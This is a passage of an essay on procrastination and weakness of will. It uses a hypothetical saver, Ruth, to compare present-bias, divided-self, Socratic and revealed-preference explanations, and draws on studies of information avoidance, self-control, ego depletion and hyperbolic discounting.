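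In a later experiment, the same researchers asked investors to name their largest shareholding, emailed them its performance over the past six months, and offered them money to answer more questions about it. Investors whose shares had risen were 20.8 percent more likely to respond than those whose shares had fallen. In a second experiment, doubling the payment raised the response rate, but by less than having a winning share did. Some people gave up money, though presumably not much, to avoid thinking about a loss they already knew about.

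Clients with a loss on one share also traded their other shares less, and Quispe–Torreblanca and colleagues could explain almost all of this by the clients' less frequent logins. As with Ruth's inbox, people stayed away from a website they needed for other things because they didn't want to see one unpleasant number.

None of this shows that investors neglected something they endorsed, because the records don't include what they thought they ought to do. Avoidance may even have helped some of them. Sicherman and colleagues suggest that people who don't look during a downturn are less likely to sell in a panic. The harm is clearer for bank accounts. In *The Ostrich in Us*, Olafsson and Pagel (2017) used data from a financial app in Iceland and found that people logged in less when they had more consumer debt, and more when their balance went from negative to positive. The app's users could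 have avoided substantial penalty charges by checking more often.

The financial journalist James B. Stewart described a clear case of neglect in a column. By his own rules, developed over decades, it was time to buy shares. But to buy them he had to log in, and he would first see the value of his portfolio. "I haven't looked in days," he wrote. "I don't want to look now."

People also avoid preparing for things that may go wrong. Sirois found that procrastinators are less likely to replace smoke detector batteries or deal with hazards at home, even when earlier neglect has caused an accident.

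Others arrange things so that a failure won't reveal much about them, which psychologists call self-handicapping. The classic experiments are in *Drug choice as a self-handicapping strategy in response to noncontingent success* (Berglas and Jones, 1978). In the first, college students worked on a set of problems, some of which had no solution, and the researchers told all of them that they had done well. Before a second test, each student chose between a drug said to help performance and one said to harm it. Men who had worked on the insoluble problems preferred the harmful drug. They didn't know how they had succeeded and presumably expected to fail the second time, when they could blame the drug. A second experiment found the same preference among men, but women in the first experiment did not show it, so the effect may not be general. Delay can provide a similar excuse, since a student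 who starts an essay the night before it is due can blame a bad mark on lack of time.

### Pleasant beliefs

Someone who avoids bad news can go on believing that things are fine. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, built a model of why people might hold beliefs that are more hopeful than the evidence warrants. It has three main assumptions:

- People enjoy expecting good things, so a hopeful belief gives them pleasure now.
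- They act on what they believe, so a belief that is too hopeful leads to worse decisions.
- Their beliefs settle where average well-being over time is highest, counting both the pleasure and the results of the decisions.

People don't choose these beliefs consciously and don't know that they are biased. They can overestimate the chance of something possible but can't believe something they know to be impossible.

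In this model a little optimism is usually worth having. Suppose that each percentage point by which Ruth overestimates her chance of a comfortable retirement gives her 0.1 units of pleasure. She also saves too little as a result, which does harm equal to 0.005 times the square of the overestimate. These numbers are invented, and the model itself is more general:

| Overestimate (percentage points) | Pleasure | Harm | Net gain |
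|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The best overestimate is 10 points. Overestimating by a few points does very little harm because a plan that is almost right works almost as well as the best one. If mistakes did four times as much harm, the best overestimate would be 2.5 points, so people should be more realistic when more is at stake. In Brunnermeier and Parker's example, an academic begins by thinking "This paper will be easy to write", but considers the odds more carefully when asked to commit to presenting it next week.

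If Ruth believes that her pension is on course, she has no reason to fill in the form, and some reason not to read a statement that would prove her wrong. But then she doesn't think the form is worth an hour, so she isn't neglecting a means she endorses. The model therefore can't fully explain the behavior of the employees in the pension survey, most of whom said they were saving too little.

Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, applied the model to Huntington disease, a fatal brain disorder that usually begins in early middle age. The child of someone with the disease has a 50 percent chance of inheriting it. A blood test, available since 1993, can show whether someone will develop it. There is no cure, but the result could help people decide whether to have children and when to retire.

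The researchers used records of 1,001 people at risk in the United States and Canada, none of whom had taken the test when they joined the study. Over about ten years, fewer than 10 percent took it to find out whether they would become ill. People who remained untested were far too optimistic about their risk. Among those whose symptoms made the examining doctors at least 99 percent confident that they had the disease, the average estimate of their own risk was 52 percent, and 11 percent said they had no chance of having it. Untested people also retired at about the same rate as people who knew they didn't have the mutation, even when their symptoms implied a risk of 90 percent or more.

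Fear of the test could explain why so few people took it, but someone who was only afraid of the test could still estimate her risk accurately and plan for it. Oster and colleagues argue that the pleasure of hope explains the hopeful estimates, which fear alone does not. The test would end that hope for anyone who has the mutation. The model also fits the fact that people were more likely to take the test as their symptoms grew, since planning for a healthy life does more harm when illness is more likely.

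However, the disease itself may cause some of the optimism. Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, point out that the disease damages brain circuits people need to notice their own impairments. Patients underrate their own difficulties but can judge other people's accurately, and some remain unaware of their symptoms despite knowing they carry the mutation. People with the clearest symptoms were also the most likely to report zero risk, but in the model, the share of people who report zero risk can't rise as the true risk rises.

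This objection weakens the most striking figures, which come from people who were almost certainly ill already. It is a weaker explanation of why people without symptoms avoided the test, since many of them didn't have the disease.

### Dread as an immediate cost

A defender of the present-bias model could accept almost all of this. Dread is unpleasant today and the benefits of acting come later, so they could count dread as another immediate cost. Even supporters of the mood-repair view sometimes describe procrastination in these terms. Sirois and Giguère (2018), for example, say that the tasks procrastinators avoid may have immediate costs but distant gains.

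The arithmetic supports the defender. With a β of 0.89, the Berkeley estimate for effort, a naive Ruth fills in the form at once, because it takes 10 units of effort and she would start to delay only at about 16. Adding 7 units of dread brings the total to 17, and she delays every day. The Berkeley students were transcribing Greek letters, which is dull but not frightening. So a mild present bias that produced only small delays in the experiment may, together with dread, produce long delays over pensions and medical appointments.

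The present-bias model doesn't explain how strong the dread is or why it changes. On the mood-repair view, Ruth's dread depends on her mood and on how long she has already delayed. A treatment that reduced dread and got people to act would not show which view was right, because the present-bias model also predicts less delay when dread is weaker.

Asking people what they expect to feel would be more informative. Suppose β = 1, so that Ruth has no present bias. If the dread were the same every day, she would still fill in the form at once. But suppose she feels 10 units of dread tonight and expects only 5 tomorrow. She waits, because she expects to avoid 5 units of dread and loses only 2 units of benefit. If she makes the same mistaken forecast every night, she never fills in the form. Sirois and Pychyl describe someone with an unused gym membership who thinks each day that she will feel more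 like exercising tomorrow. Researchers could ask people with an overdue task how unpleasant they expect it to seem the next day, and then ask them again when the day comes. If people regularly expected less dread than they went on to feel, their mistaken forecasts could explain at least some of their delay without present bias.

Information avoidance doesn't require present bias either. Logging in takes the same few seconds whether the market is up or down, so only the feelings differ. Karlsson and colleagues' model of the login data has no discounting, and they say that adding it would only make people more inclined to put off bad news.

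To find out whether present bias contributes, researchers could ask people to decide in advance. If Ruth avoids her pension statement only because the unpleasant moment is immediate, she should agree in January to hear the figures in June, then try to get out of it when June comes. If she is protecting a pleasant belief that she hopes to keep for years, she should refuse in January too. Oster and colleagues note that more people say they would take a genetic test when asked hypothetically than take one when it is available. Present bias could produce this gap, but a hypothetical yes isn't a commitment. A better experiment would make the advance choice binding for a random subset of people and let the rest choose again on the day.

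## The view that the mind is divided against itself

In the present-bias model, the naive Ruth judges every evening that tomorrow is the better day, and she acts on that judgment without inner conflict. But many people believe, while putting something off, that they should be doing it now. One explanation is that the mind has parts that want different things, and that the part of Ruth that endorses the form doesn't control what she does tonight. A subagent is a part that we model as having its own preferences.

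This view offers another way to understand akrasia. Sebo, in *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia*, describes someone whose "work self" cares a bit more about her career and whose "family self" cares a bit more about her family. At home in the morning, she may think that she, as a whole person, has most reason to leave for work at nine, but that the part of her now in control has most reason to leave at ten. If she leaves at ten, she acts on one judgment about what is best and against another, more comprehensive one. Unlike Davidson's akratic person, who never quite concludes that the other action is better, she reaches that conclusion but acts for a part of herself instead.

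This doesn't tell us when the whole person will get her way. Three better-known models do, and they disagree about what makes self-control hard.

### A planner and many doers

The economists Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin published the first of these models in 1981. When Thaler won the Nobel prize in economics, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) said the model dealt with people who can work out the best plan but fail to carry it out.

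An early draft of Shefrin and Thaler's *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1978) starts from a gap in Strotz's work on changing preferences. Suppose that at three in the afternoon a man always wants fish for dinner, but by dinner time he always wants meat. If he shops at three, it isn't clear what he should buy. Now suppose he always orders too much in restaurants because he is hungry and can smell the kitchen. It makes sense for him to phone in his order at three. His preferences change in both cases, but he regards the earlier preference as the right one only in the second. Shefrin and Thaler wanted to model someone in conflict at a single moment, as well as someone who changes her mind.

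Shefrin and Thaler treat a person as an organisation with one planner, who cares about the person's whole life, and a separate doer for each period, who controls spending in that period and cares only about that period. Without restraint, the first doer would borrow against all the person's future income and spend it at once. The planner can restrain him with rules that limit what he can do, or with guilt, which makes spending less enjoyable. Shefrin and Thaler assume that guilt strong enough to change what a doer does also makes him worse off overall. So the planner stops adding guilt when any more would harm today's doer more than it would help later ones, which leaves some overspending.

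Rules avoid that drawback but are inflexible. Shefrin and Thaler compare the planner to a bank owner who hires someone to approve loans. The employee is as good a judge of borrowers as the owner, but may get careless because he doesn't keep the profits. The owner may therefore make him follow a scoring formula, even though careful interviews would pick better borrowers. People may likewise follow personal rules that sometimes lose them money. Many students turned down subsidised loans at 3 percent interest, though they could have made a sure profit by putting the money in a savings account. Shefrin and Thaler think these students had a rule against borrowing. Some may just have disliked the paperwork.

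The model is better at explaining why Ruth saves too little each month than why she leaves the form in the drawer. To save more from every pay cheque, she would have to feel guilty every month. But completing the form would take only one evening of guilt and would benefit her for years, so a sensible planner should be willing to impose that guilt.

### A rising cost of self-control

Fudenberg and Levine (2004), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, describe the cost of self-control more exactly. In their model, a patient long-run self faces a new short-run self in each period. Both enjoy the same things in the present, but the short-run self gives no weight to the future. The long-run self can make the short-run self choose differently, at a cost that depends on how much immediate enjoyment the short-run self gives up.

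Suppose Ruth would gain 2 units of benefit a day from the form, but filling it in means giving up an evening's entertainment. The entertainment is worth 10 units to her on nine evenings out of ten, and 2 on the tenth, when there is nothing on. For each unit she gives up, she loses another 2 units through the effort of self-control. If she fills in the form on a good evening, she therefore loses 10 + 20 = 30. If she waits for a dull evening, she can expect to lose ten days of benefits, worth 20, and then 2 + 4 = 6 when she fills it in, a total of 26, so she waits. If self-control took no effort, she would lose 10 by filling in the form tonight and 22 by waiting, so she would do it tonight.

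Fudenberg and Levine prove that in a model of this kind, the expected delay is longer when self-control is harder. Their Ruth knowingly waits for a dull evening and is right to expect one, so she isn't naive. But if every evening were equally entertaining, she would either do the form at once or never do it. When some readers objected that this prediction was wrong, Fudenberg and Levine answered that real evenings vary, and that the question is whether they vary enough to explain the delays we see. For Ruth to delay a year over a form worth 2 units a day, either dull evenings must be very rare or self-control must be extremely hard.

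They also argue that each further increase in self-control is harder than the last. Their evidence is a 1999 experiment by Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin, who asked people to remember a number while walking to a table with chocolate cake and fruit salad. Of those remembering seven digits, 63 percent chose the cake, compared with 41 percent of those remembering two. When the table held only photographs of the desserts, the figures were 45 and 42 percent. If remembering and resisting use the same mental resources, and each further demand on them is harder to meet than the last, then resisting cake is harder for someone who is already busy remembering. If so, people will neglect more of what they endorse when they have a lot on their minds.

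### Bargaining with later selves

Ainslie, the psychiatrist who studied self-control in pigeons, describes a person as a succession of selves with no planner over them in *Procrastination* (Ainslie, 2008). Each self discounts the future hyperbolically and controls only what she does now. She holds back because she thinks that if she gives in today, she will probably give in next time too.

Suppose Ruth means to spend an hour on her finances every Saturday for ten weeks. The hour brings 10 units of benefit a week later, and watching television instead is worth 6 units immediately. If *k* is 1 per week, she values the benefit at 10/2 = 5, so television wins. A month ahead she would have preferred the work, at 10/6 = 1.7 against 6/5 = 1.2. Here is what four plans for the ten Saturdays are worth to her on the first one:

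| Today | The other nine Saturdays | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Television | Work | 21.2 |
| Work | Work | 20.2 |
| Television | Television | 17.6 |
| Work | Television | 16.6 |

If she has to make the same choice for all ten Saturdays, she prefers to work, though on any single Saturday she would rather watch television. This happens only because her discounting is hyperbolic. An exponential discounter who valued each week half as much as the one before would compare 5 with 6 today, 2.5 with 3 next week and so on, and would never prefer work however many weeks she added up.

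But she would most like to watch television today and work on all the other Saturdays. Next week's Ruth will feel the same about her own Saturday, and if every self makes this exception, Ruth will watch television every Saturday. Her selves rank the outcomes as players do in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. When the game repeats, players may cooperate because they fear losing the other's cooperation later.

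Ruth will keep her rule today if a lapse would make her pessimistic enough about the later Saturdays. Suppose, for simplicity, that she will either work on all nine or on none. Working on them is worth 15.2 to her now and watching television is worth 11.6, so keeping the rule on those days is worth about 3.6. Watching television today would gain her 1. She therefore resists if a lapse would lower her chance of keeping the rule later by more than about 28 percentage points.

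At first she may be 90 percent confident, and think that a lapse would bring this down to 50. The lapse would lose her 0.4 × 3.6, or about 1.4 units, which is more than the 1 unit she would gain from watching television, so she works. Suppose she then misses three Saturdays because of flu, a visitor and a bad week. Now she is only 40 percent confident, and thinks that another lapse would bring this down to 20. She would lose about 0.7 units, which is less than she would gain, so she watches television. The work and the television are worth the same to her as before, but she no longer trusts herself enough for the rule to be worth protecting.

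Excuses matter for the same reason. If Ruth skips a Saturday for her son's piano recital, she learns almost nothing about whether she will skip the next one, and the rule survives. If she skips it because she is tired, she can expect to skip more Saturdays, since she will often be tired. Ainslie thinks that people do best with rules that leave no room for argument, which is why giving up alcohol altogether can be easier than drinking moderately. No such rule exists for procrastination, since everyone has to put off most of what they could be doing, and "tomorrow when I'm rested" is sometimes a good reason. Ruth can also obey her rule but defeat its purpose by spending the hour tidying her desk and checking her email.

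*Willpower with and without effort* (Ainslie, 2021) adds that people sometimes protect their confidence by giving up on part of their lives. A student who loses her nerve when speaking in class may decide that she "can't talk in class", so that further failures there don't make her doubt her courage elsewhere. Similarly, Ruth might decide that she is hopeless with money. She would still endorse the form, but she would no longer treat it as a test of herself.

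There is less evidence for this theory than for hyperbolic discounting itself. The psychologists Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello had students make similar choices every week, and the students chose the larger, later reward more often when the researchers had suggested that the current choice predicted the later ones. Ainslie concedes that this isn't proof and relies partly on a thought experiment by his colleague John Monterosso. Suppose an angel tells a smoker who wants to quit that she will be free of the habit from tomorrow, whether or not she has a cigarette now. Most people would see little reason for her to refuse one. If the angel tells her instead that she will never manage to quit, refusing seems pointless too. So the motive to refuse seems to depend on what refusing implies about later choices.

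In the basic form of Fudenberg and Levine's model, by contrast, a lapse last Saturday doesn't affect the chance of a lapse this Saturday, because the difficulty of self-control depends only on the current options.

### What brain scans show

If patience and impatience belong to different parts of the mind, they might also belong to different parts of the brain. In 2004 Samuel McClure, David Laibson, George Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen scanned students who were choosing between smaller gift certificates sooner and larger ones later. Several areas associated with reward, including the ventral striatum and medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when the student could get a certificate that day. Other areas, in the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex, were about equally active whatever the delay. When students chose the later certificate, this second group was more active relative to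 the first. McClure and his co-authors concluded that one system values immediate rewards and another values rewards at any delay. Fudenberg and Levine cited the study to support their model of two selves.

Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher reached a different conclusion in 2007. They offered people 20 dollars now or a larger sum later, and worked out each person's discount curve from her choices. Activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex rose and fell with the value the person placed on the later sum. These are largely the areas that McClure's group had linked to immediate rewards. If they tracked only immediate rewards, their activity should have dropped with delay faster than the person's choices implied, and it didn't. Kable and Glimcher's account also explains the earlier result. People usually value an immediate reward more, so an area that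 tracks value will be more active when one is available.

Most later work has favoured a single value signal, but it has also found evidence of a separate control process. In 2009 Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel scanned dieters choosing snacks. In those who resisted unhealthy food, the value signal reflected health as well as taste, and part of the lateral prefrontal cortex was more active. A year later, Bernd Figner and colleagues used magnetic stimulation to disrupt the left lateral prefrontal cortex. People then chose immediate rewards more often, though they rated the rewards the same as before. The first study suggests that control changes how much people value the options, and the second that it changes whether they choose the option they value more. Neither account requires separate patient and impatient systems for assigning value.

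Ainslie also objects to explaining impatience by a "hot" system that responds to immediate pleasures, because people are impatient even when both rewards are months away, and when they put off one mildly boring task by doing another.

### Does willpower run down?

A popular theory held that willpower is a resource that people use up. In a 1998 experiment by Roy Baumeister and colleagues, hungry students sat in front of fresh chocolate cookies but could eat only radishes. They then gave up on an impossible puzzle after about 8 minutes, while students who had been free to eat the cookies lasted about 19. In 2010, Martin Hagger and colleagues pooled 198 tests of the idea and found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations, which is fairly large.

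The effect nearly vanished in bigger and more careful studies. A 2016 replication led by Hagger, with more than 2,100 participants in 23 laboratories, found an effect of 0.04. In 2021 Kathleen Vohs and colleagues reported 0.06 from 36 laboratories and more than 3,500 participants. Neither result was distinguishable from zero. Junhua Dang and colleagues did find an effect that year in a replication across 12 laboratories, but it was only 0.10. These experiments all used short tasks, so they don't rule out that months of strain wear people down. But the original evidence also came from short tasks, and it no longer supports the theory.

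Even before these results, there was reason to doubt that people literally ran out of anything. Ainslie cites a 2006 finding by Mark Muraven that people who expect an effortful task show the same drop in self-control as people who have just done one. He infers that the drop is in their willingness to make an effort. But someone saving a scarce resource for later would behave the same way, so this finding alone doesn't settle the matter.

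The replications weaken a later version of the dual-self model, presented in *Timing and Self-Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2012), in which the difficulty of self-control depends on how much of it a person has recently used. The replications matter less for the cake experiment, in which people had to remember the number and resist the cake at the same time.

### Why selection might leave conflict in place

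Guilt and self-control take effort that an undivided mind could use for something else, so one might expect natural selection to have removed this inner conflict.

Livnat and Pippenger (2006), in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, show mathematically that under physiological limits, the best decision-making system for a single purpose can contain "selfish" agents that conflict with one another. For example, an animal's brain might be too small to weigh food against danger in every situation. The animal may then do best with one simple circuit that always pushes toward food and another that always pushes away from danger, with the stronger push deciding. Each circuit will sometimes push the wrong way, but a circuit that never did so might need more neurons than the animal has. The theorem shows that selection on the whole animal could produce conflicting parts, not that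 it did so in humans.

Experiments with artificial agents provide some support for this view. In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), Zack Dulberg and colleagues simulated agents that had to keep several internal variables, comparable to energy or water, near target levels. The variables ran down over time, and the agent had to move around a simple world to find what would restore them. One kind of agent learned from a single score that combined all its needs. The other kind had a separate learner for each need, rewarded only for that need. According to *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review, these learners compete only when the agent selects an action.

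The divided agents kept their variables closer to the targets and coped better when the world changed or the researchers added more needs. Dulberg and colleagues trace much of the advantage to exploration. When one variable runs low, the learner responsible for it has more influence, and the agent goes to places it would otherwise ignore. Designers usually have to add random moves to make a learner with a single score explore. In an earlier paper, *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), the team found that divided agents needed few such moves and learned from less experience.

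These results help explain why a mind might have parts, but not why Ruth's far-sighted part keeps losing. The simulated subagents have different needs, but they don't differ in how much weight they give the future. The agent attends to each subagent when its need becomes urgent, and a pension form may never feel urgent.

*Efficiently irrational* (Glimcher, 2022) explains inconsistent choices without any conflict within the mind. Representing values precisely takes energy, so a brain that saves energy will be somewhat imprecise and make some inconsistent choices. Imprecision alone explains Ruth's case poorly, though, because random errors should sometimes lead her to do the form. If she had even a 1 percent chance of doing it each evening, the form would have about a 4 percent chance of still being in the drawer after 330 evenings.

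### Can subagents explain anything?

A sceptic will say that subagents can explain anything Ruth does, because a theorist can invent new parts and adjust their strength to fit. If she fills in the form, the theorist can say that her planner won, and if she watches television, that a doer did. Fudenberg and Levine's dual-self model adds to this worry. They prove that its two selves behave exactly like a single decision-maker who loses utility by exercising self-control, and they say that the model could equally be described that way. If so, Ruth's choices could never show that she has two selves.

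In *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?*, the philosopher Julia Haas makes a similar complaint about philosophers' accounts of willpower. These accounts rely on everyday ideas about desire, which are too permissive to settle disputes between the accounts. Haas would keep theories of a divided mind but constrain them. The parts should match what neuroscience and computational models independently support, and the theory should include a rule for which part prevails. On the rule Haas thinks best supported, the parts compete and the winner takes all. This implies that nobody can resist her strongest desire at the very moment she has it. The result is unwelcome, since most people think they have done so, but it shows that a theory constrained in this way can't be made to fit anything whatsoever.

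Constraints of this kind also make the economic models testable. Suppose a diner would choose fruit over cake, and then a waiter brings out a lavish sundae. If the effort of self-control rises faster than the value of what she gives up, the sundae makes holding out for fruit much harder, and she may compromise on the cake. If the effort rises only in proportion, the sundae should make no difference to her choice between cake and fruit. Both predictions stay the same whether the model is described as one self or two.

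Sebo points out that the unified self is a simplification as well. Someone who says she values work and family equally may be describing an average of how she is at the office and at home, which may not predict well what she does in either place. By the sceptic's own standard, the claim "Ruth wants a comfortable retirement" also has to help predict what Ruth does on a Tuesday night.

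## The view that nothing weak is going on

The explanations so far all assume that something keeps Ruth from acting on her judgment that the form is worth an hour. Other writers deny this. They variously argue that she misjudges her options, that she doesn't want the pension as much as she says, that putting things off makes sense in an uncertain world, or that she never learned how to pursue a goal. If any of them is right, more willpower wouldn't help her.

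### Socrates and the art of measurement

The oldest version is in Plato's *Protagoras* (in W. R. M. Lamb's translation of 1924). Most people, Socrates observes, think that a man can know what is best and still not do it, because pleasure or fear overcomes him. He argues against them roughly as follows:

1. People call the pleasures of food and drink bad only when they lead to disease and poverty, which are painful. They call surgery good, though it hurts, because it leads to health. So by "good" they mean whatever brings more pleasure than pain in the end.
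2. If the good is simply the pleasant, then "he did wrong because pleasure overcame him" means "he did wrong because the good overcame him", which is ridiculous. It can only mean that he accepted a greater evil in exchange for a lesser good.
3. He would make such a bad exchange only if he got the sizes wrong. This is easy to do, because pleasures and pains look larger when they are near, as objects do.
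4. What he lacks is therefore an art of measurement, and someone who had it would not go wrong.

Plato's Socrates concludes that when pleasure seems to overcome someone, the cause is "ignorance in the highest degree", and that no one willingly goes after what he thinks is bad.

The naive Ruth of the present-bias model fits this description well, since she misjudges her options every evening.

But the third step is doubtful. The moon looks no bigger than a coin held at arm's length, even to people who know its size. A nearby pleasure might likewise keep its pull on someone who has measured it correctly. Suppose Ruth says as she turns on the television that she will be sorry by bedtime, and she is. Her forecast was right, so it is hard to say what she was ignorant of. The argument also works only if pleasure is the only good. If Ruth values her independence in old age for its own sake, giving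 it up for an evening's entertainment isn't choosing less of the same thing over more, and the description no longer sounds ridiculous.

Aristotle replied in Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that Socrates' theory "evidently conflicts with experience", but his own account concedes much of it. He distinguishes knowing something from merely being able to say it, as a drunk man can recite the verses of the philosopher Empedocles. He also separates general beliefs from beliefs about the case at hand. Ruth might believe in general that one should do short jobs with lasting benefits, and in particular that this form is such a job. The particular belief determines what she does. Aristotle thinks that a person under strong desire either lacks the particular belief or can only say it, as the drunk man says the verses. The person keeps the general knowledge, and so, in another translation of Book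 7, the position that Socrates defended "actually seems to result".

Aristotle's account explains why people who act in anger or lust are often sincerely sorry an hour later, since their knowledge returns as the feeling passes. It is less convincing about calm failures. Austin's diner was calm when he helped himself, with finesse, to two portions of ice cream. Ruth is calm too, and if someone interrupted her programme to ask about the form, she could explain exactly what it would do for her. To apply Aristotle's account to her, we would have to treat her fluent and correct answers as recitation. It would then be unclear how people could show that they really know something, except by acting on it.

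### Judging people by what they do

Many economists infer what people want from what they choose and give little weight to what they say. Paul Samuelson proposed this approach, known as revealed preference, in 1938.

An economist of this kind would give the pension survey little weight. Telling a researcher that one should save more takes almost no effort, while actually saving more means having less to spend every month, and signing up means a dull hour and perhaps some unpleasant thoughts about old age. If Ruth has chosen not to sign up on 300 evenings, those choices are better evidence of what she wants than one answer on a web page. She would like a bigger pension if she had to give up less for it, just as many people would like a bigger house if it cost less.

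R. M. Hare reached a similar conclusion about judgments of what one ought to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that the function of such judgments is to guide conduct, so anyone who accepts "I ought to do *a*" also accepts the command "Let me do *a*". Anyone who sincerely accepts a command obeys it when the time comes, if they are able to. So if Ruth can fill in the form now and doesn't, she doesn't fully believe that she ought to. She may be using "ought" in what Hare calls an "inverted-commas" sense, meaning only that most people, or the people who are supposed to know about pensions, would say she ought to.

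Some of the employees in the survey probably did mean only that. The same goes for many people who say they want to learn Chinese and never open a textbook. Hare also has an explanation of why we find Ruth puzzling. If judgments about what is best had no special connection with action, he points out, ignoring one would be no odder than noticing which nearby stone is roundest and picking up a different one.

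But a judgment can be specially connected to action without always controlling it. According to the encyclopedia, some people pay lip service to standards they don't accept, but it's doubtful that everyone who seems weak-willed is doing this.

People's choices also conflict with one another, which is a problem for this view even if we don't trust what people say. The Berkeley students assigned themselves more work in advance than on the day, and over half of them accepted a free arrangement that favoured their earlier choices. Someone who foresees that she will regret giving in, and acts now to prevent it, is revealing a preference too. An economist can consistently reply that she wanted one thing on Monday and another on Saturday. But then "she did what she wanted" is true on both days, and we can't use it to decide which choice to respect or to explain why she keeps changing.

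Another problem is how large the hidden dislike would have to be. In the earlier example, the form took 10 units of effort and brought 2 units of benefit a day, or 730 over a year. For Ruth to be right to leave it undone for a year, she would have to dislike the form about 70 times as much as she admits. If she did, she could throw it away and stop thinking about it, but she keeps it in the drawer and means to do it tomorrow.

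### An unknown risk

Another defence accepts that people discount hyperbolically and denies that this is a failing. In 1998 the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou showed that hyperbolic discounting can be the correct response to a risk of unknown size.

Suppose the only reason to value a later reward less is that it might never come. The person who promised it may break her word, or an animal's store of food may be stolen. The hazard rate, λ, is the chance of such a loss per unit of time. If λ is known and constant, the chance that the reward is still there after a delay *t* is e^(−λt). Weighting the reward by this chance gives exponential discounting, with discount factor δ = e^(−λ).

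If λ is unknown, one has to average over its possible values, weighting each by its probability *p*(λ):

s(t) = ∫ p(λ) e^(−λt) dλ, for λ from 0 to infinity

Sozou's simplest case, which Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, reproduce, makes low hazards more likely than high ones: p(λ) = (1/k) e^(−λ/k), which has an average of *k*. Then

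s(t) = (1/k) ∫ e^(−λ(t + 1/k)) dλ = (1/k) × 1/(t + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kt),

which is the hyperbolic discount function.

A simpler example shows why this happens. Suppose half of all promises have a 1 percent chance of falling through each day, the other half have a 50 percent chance, and nobody can tell them apart. A new promise has about a 75 percent chance of lasting the first day. Nearly all the riskier promises fail within ten days, so one that lasts that long has about a 99 percent chance of lasting another day. It therefore makes sense to discount heavily for the first day of delay and hardly at all for the eleventh. *Why wait?* (2026) gives a more general formula, in which the discount curve becomes exponential again as uncertainty about the hazard disappears.

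This explains the shape of the curve when someone compares several delays on a single occasion, but not changes of mind like Ruth's. Take the earlier choice between 100 dollars in 30 days and 110 dollars in 31. With k = 0.2, the hyperbolic discounter planned to wait for the 110 but took the 100 once the 30 days were up. But a person who discounts for Sozou's reason has seen 30 days pass without the money disappearing. By the updating rule in Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, her estimate of the hazard has fallen from 0.2 a day to about 0.03. The 110 is now worth 106.9 to her, so she waits as planned. She would take the 100 only if she ignored the evidence of those 30 days.

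Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, made this objection and further argued that she should become more determined to wait as time passes. In this example her preference stays the same because she allowed for the lower hazard from the beginning, but she doesn't reverse in either case.

Their own model does produce reversals, because the uncertainty in it is about when a reward will arrive. A blackbird can watch a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, but not both. The raspberries are worth 10 units and should ripen on day 10, and the blackberries are worth 14 and should ripen on day 20. On any earlier day, each bush has a 4 percent chance of ripening. Crows arrive at a rate of 0.1 a day and eat everything. At the start, the blackberries have the higher expected value (5.2 against 4.7), partly because they may well ripen early. By day 8, if neither bush has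 ripened, the blackberries have lost much of their chance of ripening early and the raspberries are nearly due. The raspberries now have the higher expected value (8.3 against 7.0), so the bird is right to switch.

Dasgupta and Maskin prove the same for unpleasant events, so their model covers people who put off a tax return as the date approaches. But someone with good reasons to switch has no reason to stop herself from switching. The model therefore doesn't easily explain the Berkeley students who chose to bind themselves, or the savers Robert Strotz described, who put their Christmas money in accounts they couldn't easily withdraw from.

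Dasgupta and Maskin answer that evolution gave animals an urge that suits typical situations but misleads them in unusual ones. They cite experiments in which pigeons could peck a key that removed the chance to switch to a smaller, earlier reward. Few pigeons pecked the key often at first, and most of those that came to rely on it had kept switching. This is a plausible history of the urge. But if Ruth knows that her urge to wait misleads her about the form, she still has the same problem, whatever purpose the urge once served.

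### Discounting without delay

The hyperbolic pattern might also come from the difficulty of the arithmetic. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) tested this in *Complexity and Time* by removing the delay and keeping the arithmetic.

The researchers gave 500 people 18 choice problems in two forms. In the ordinary form, people made hypothetical choices, saying how much money sooner would be worth as much to them as, for example, 50 dollars in 12 months. In the other form, which they call an "atemporal mirror", people valued "50 dollars shrunk 12 times", where each shrinking took off 4 percent and the money came at once. Some participants were paid real money based on their choices in this second form.

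The mirrors have correct answers. Fifty dollars shrunk once is 48 dollars, shrunk 12 times it is about 31, and shrunk 84 times it is less than 2. A preference for early rewards cannot affect the answers, because no payment is delayed. Yet people valued the money too low when it had shrunk a few times and too high when it had shrunk many times, so their answers followed the familiar hyperbolic pattern. In the ordinary problems, people's annual discount rate fell by 5.6 percentage points with each extra year of delay. In the mirrors, it fell by 4.8 points with each extra 12 rounds of shrinking, which is 86 percent as much.

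Enke and colleagues fitted the quasi-hyperbolic formula to the mirror answers and got a δ of 0.96, which was correct, and a β of 0.85, which should have been 1. An economist who saw only these estimates would have diagnosed present bias, even though the participants weren't waiting for anything. The apparent bias is larger than in the pooled studies of money, where β was 0.94.

Within each type of problem, the value a person gave a delayed sum also correlated at 0.34 with the value she gave its mirror. This is roughly as strong as the correlation between the same people's answers to identical delay questions several months apart. Part of it may come from people who hurry through and choose a row near the middle of every list. Those answers would still be mistakes rather than preferences, but they might be better evidence of how people fill in lists than of how they choose in everyday life.

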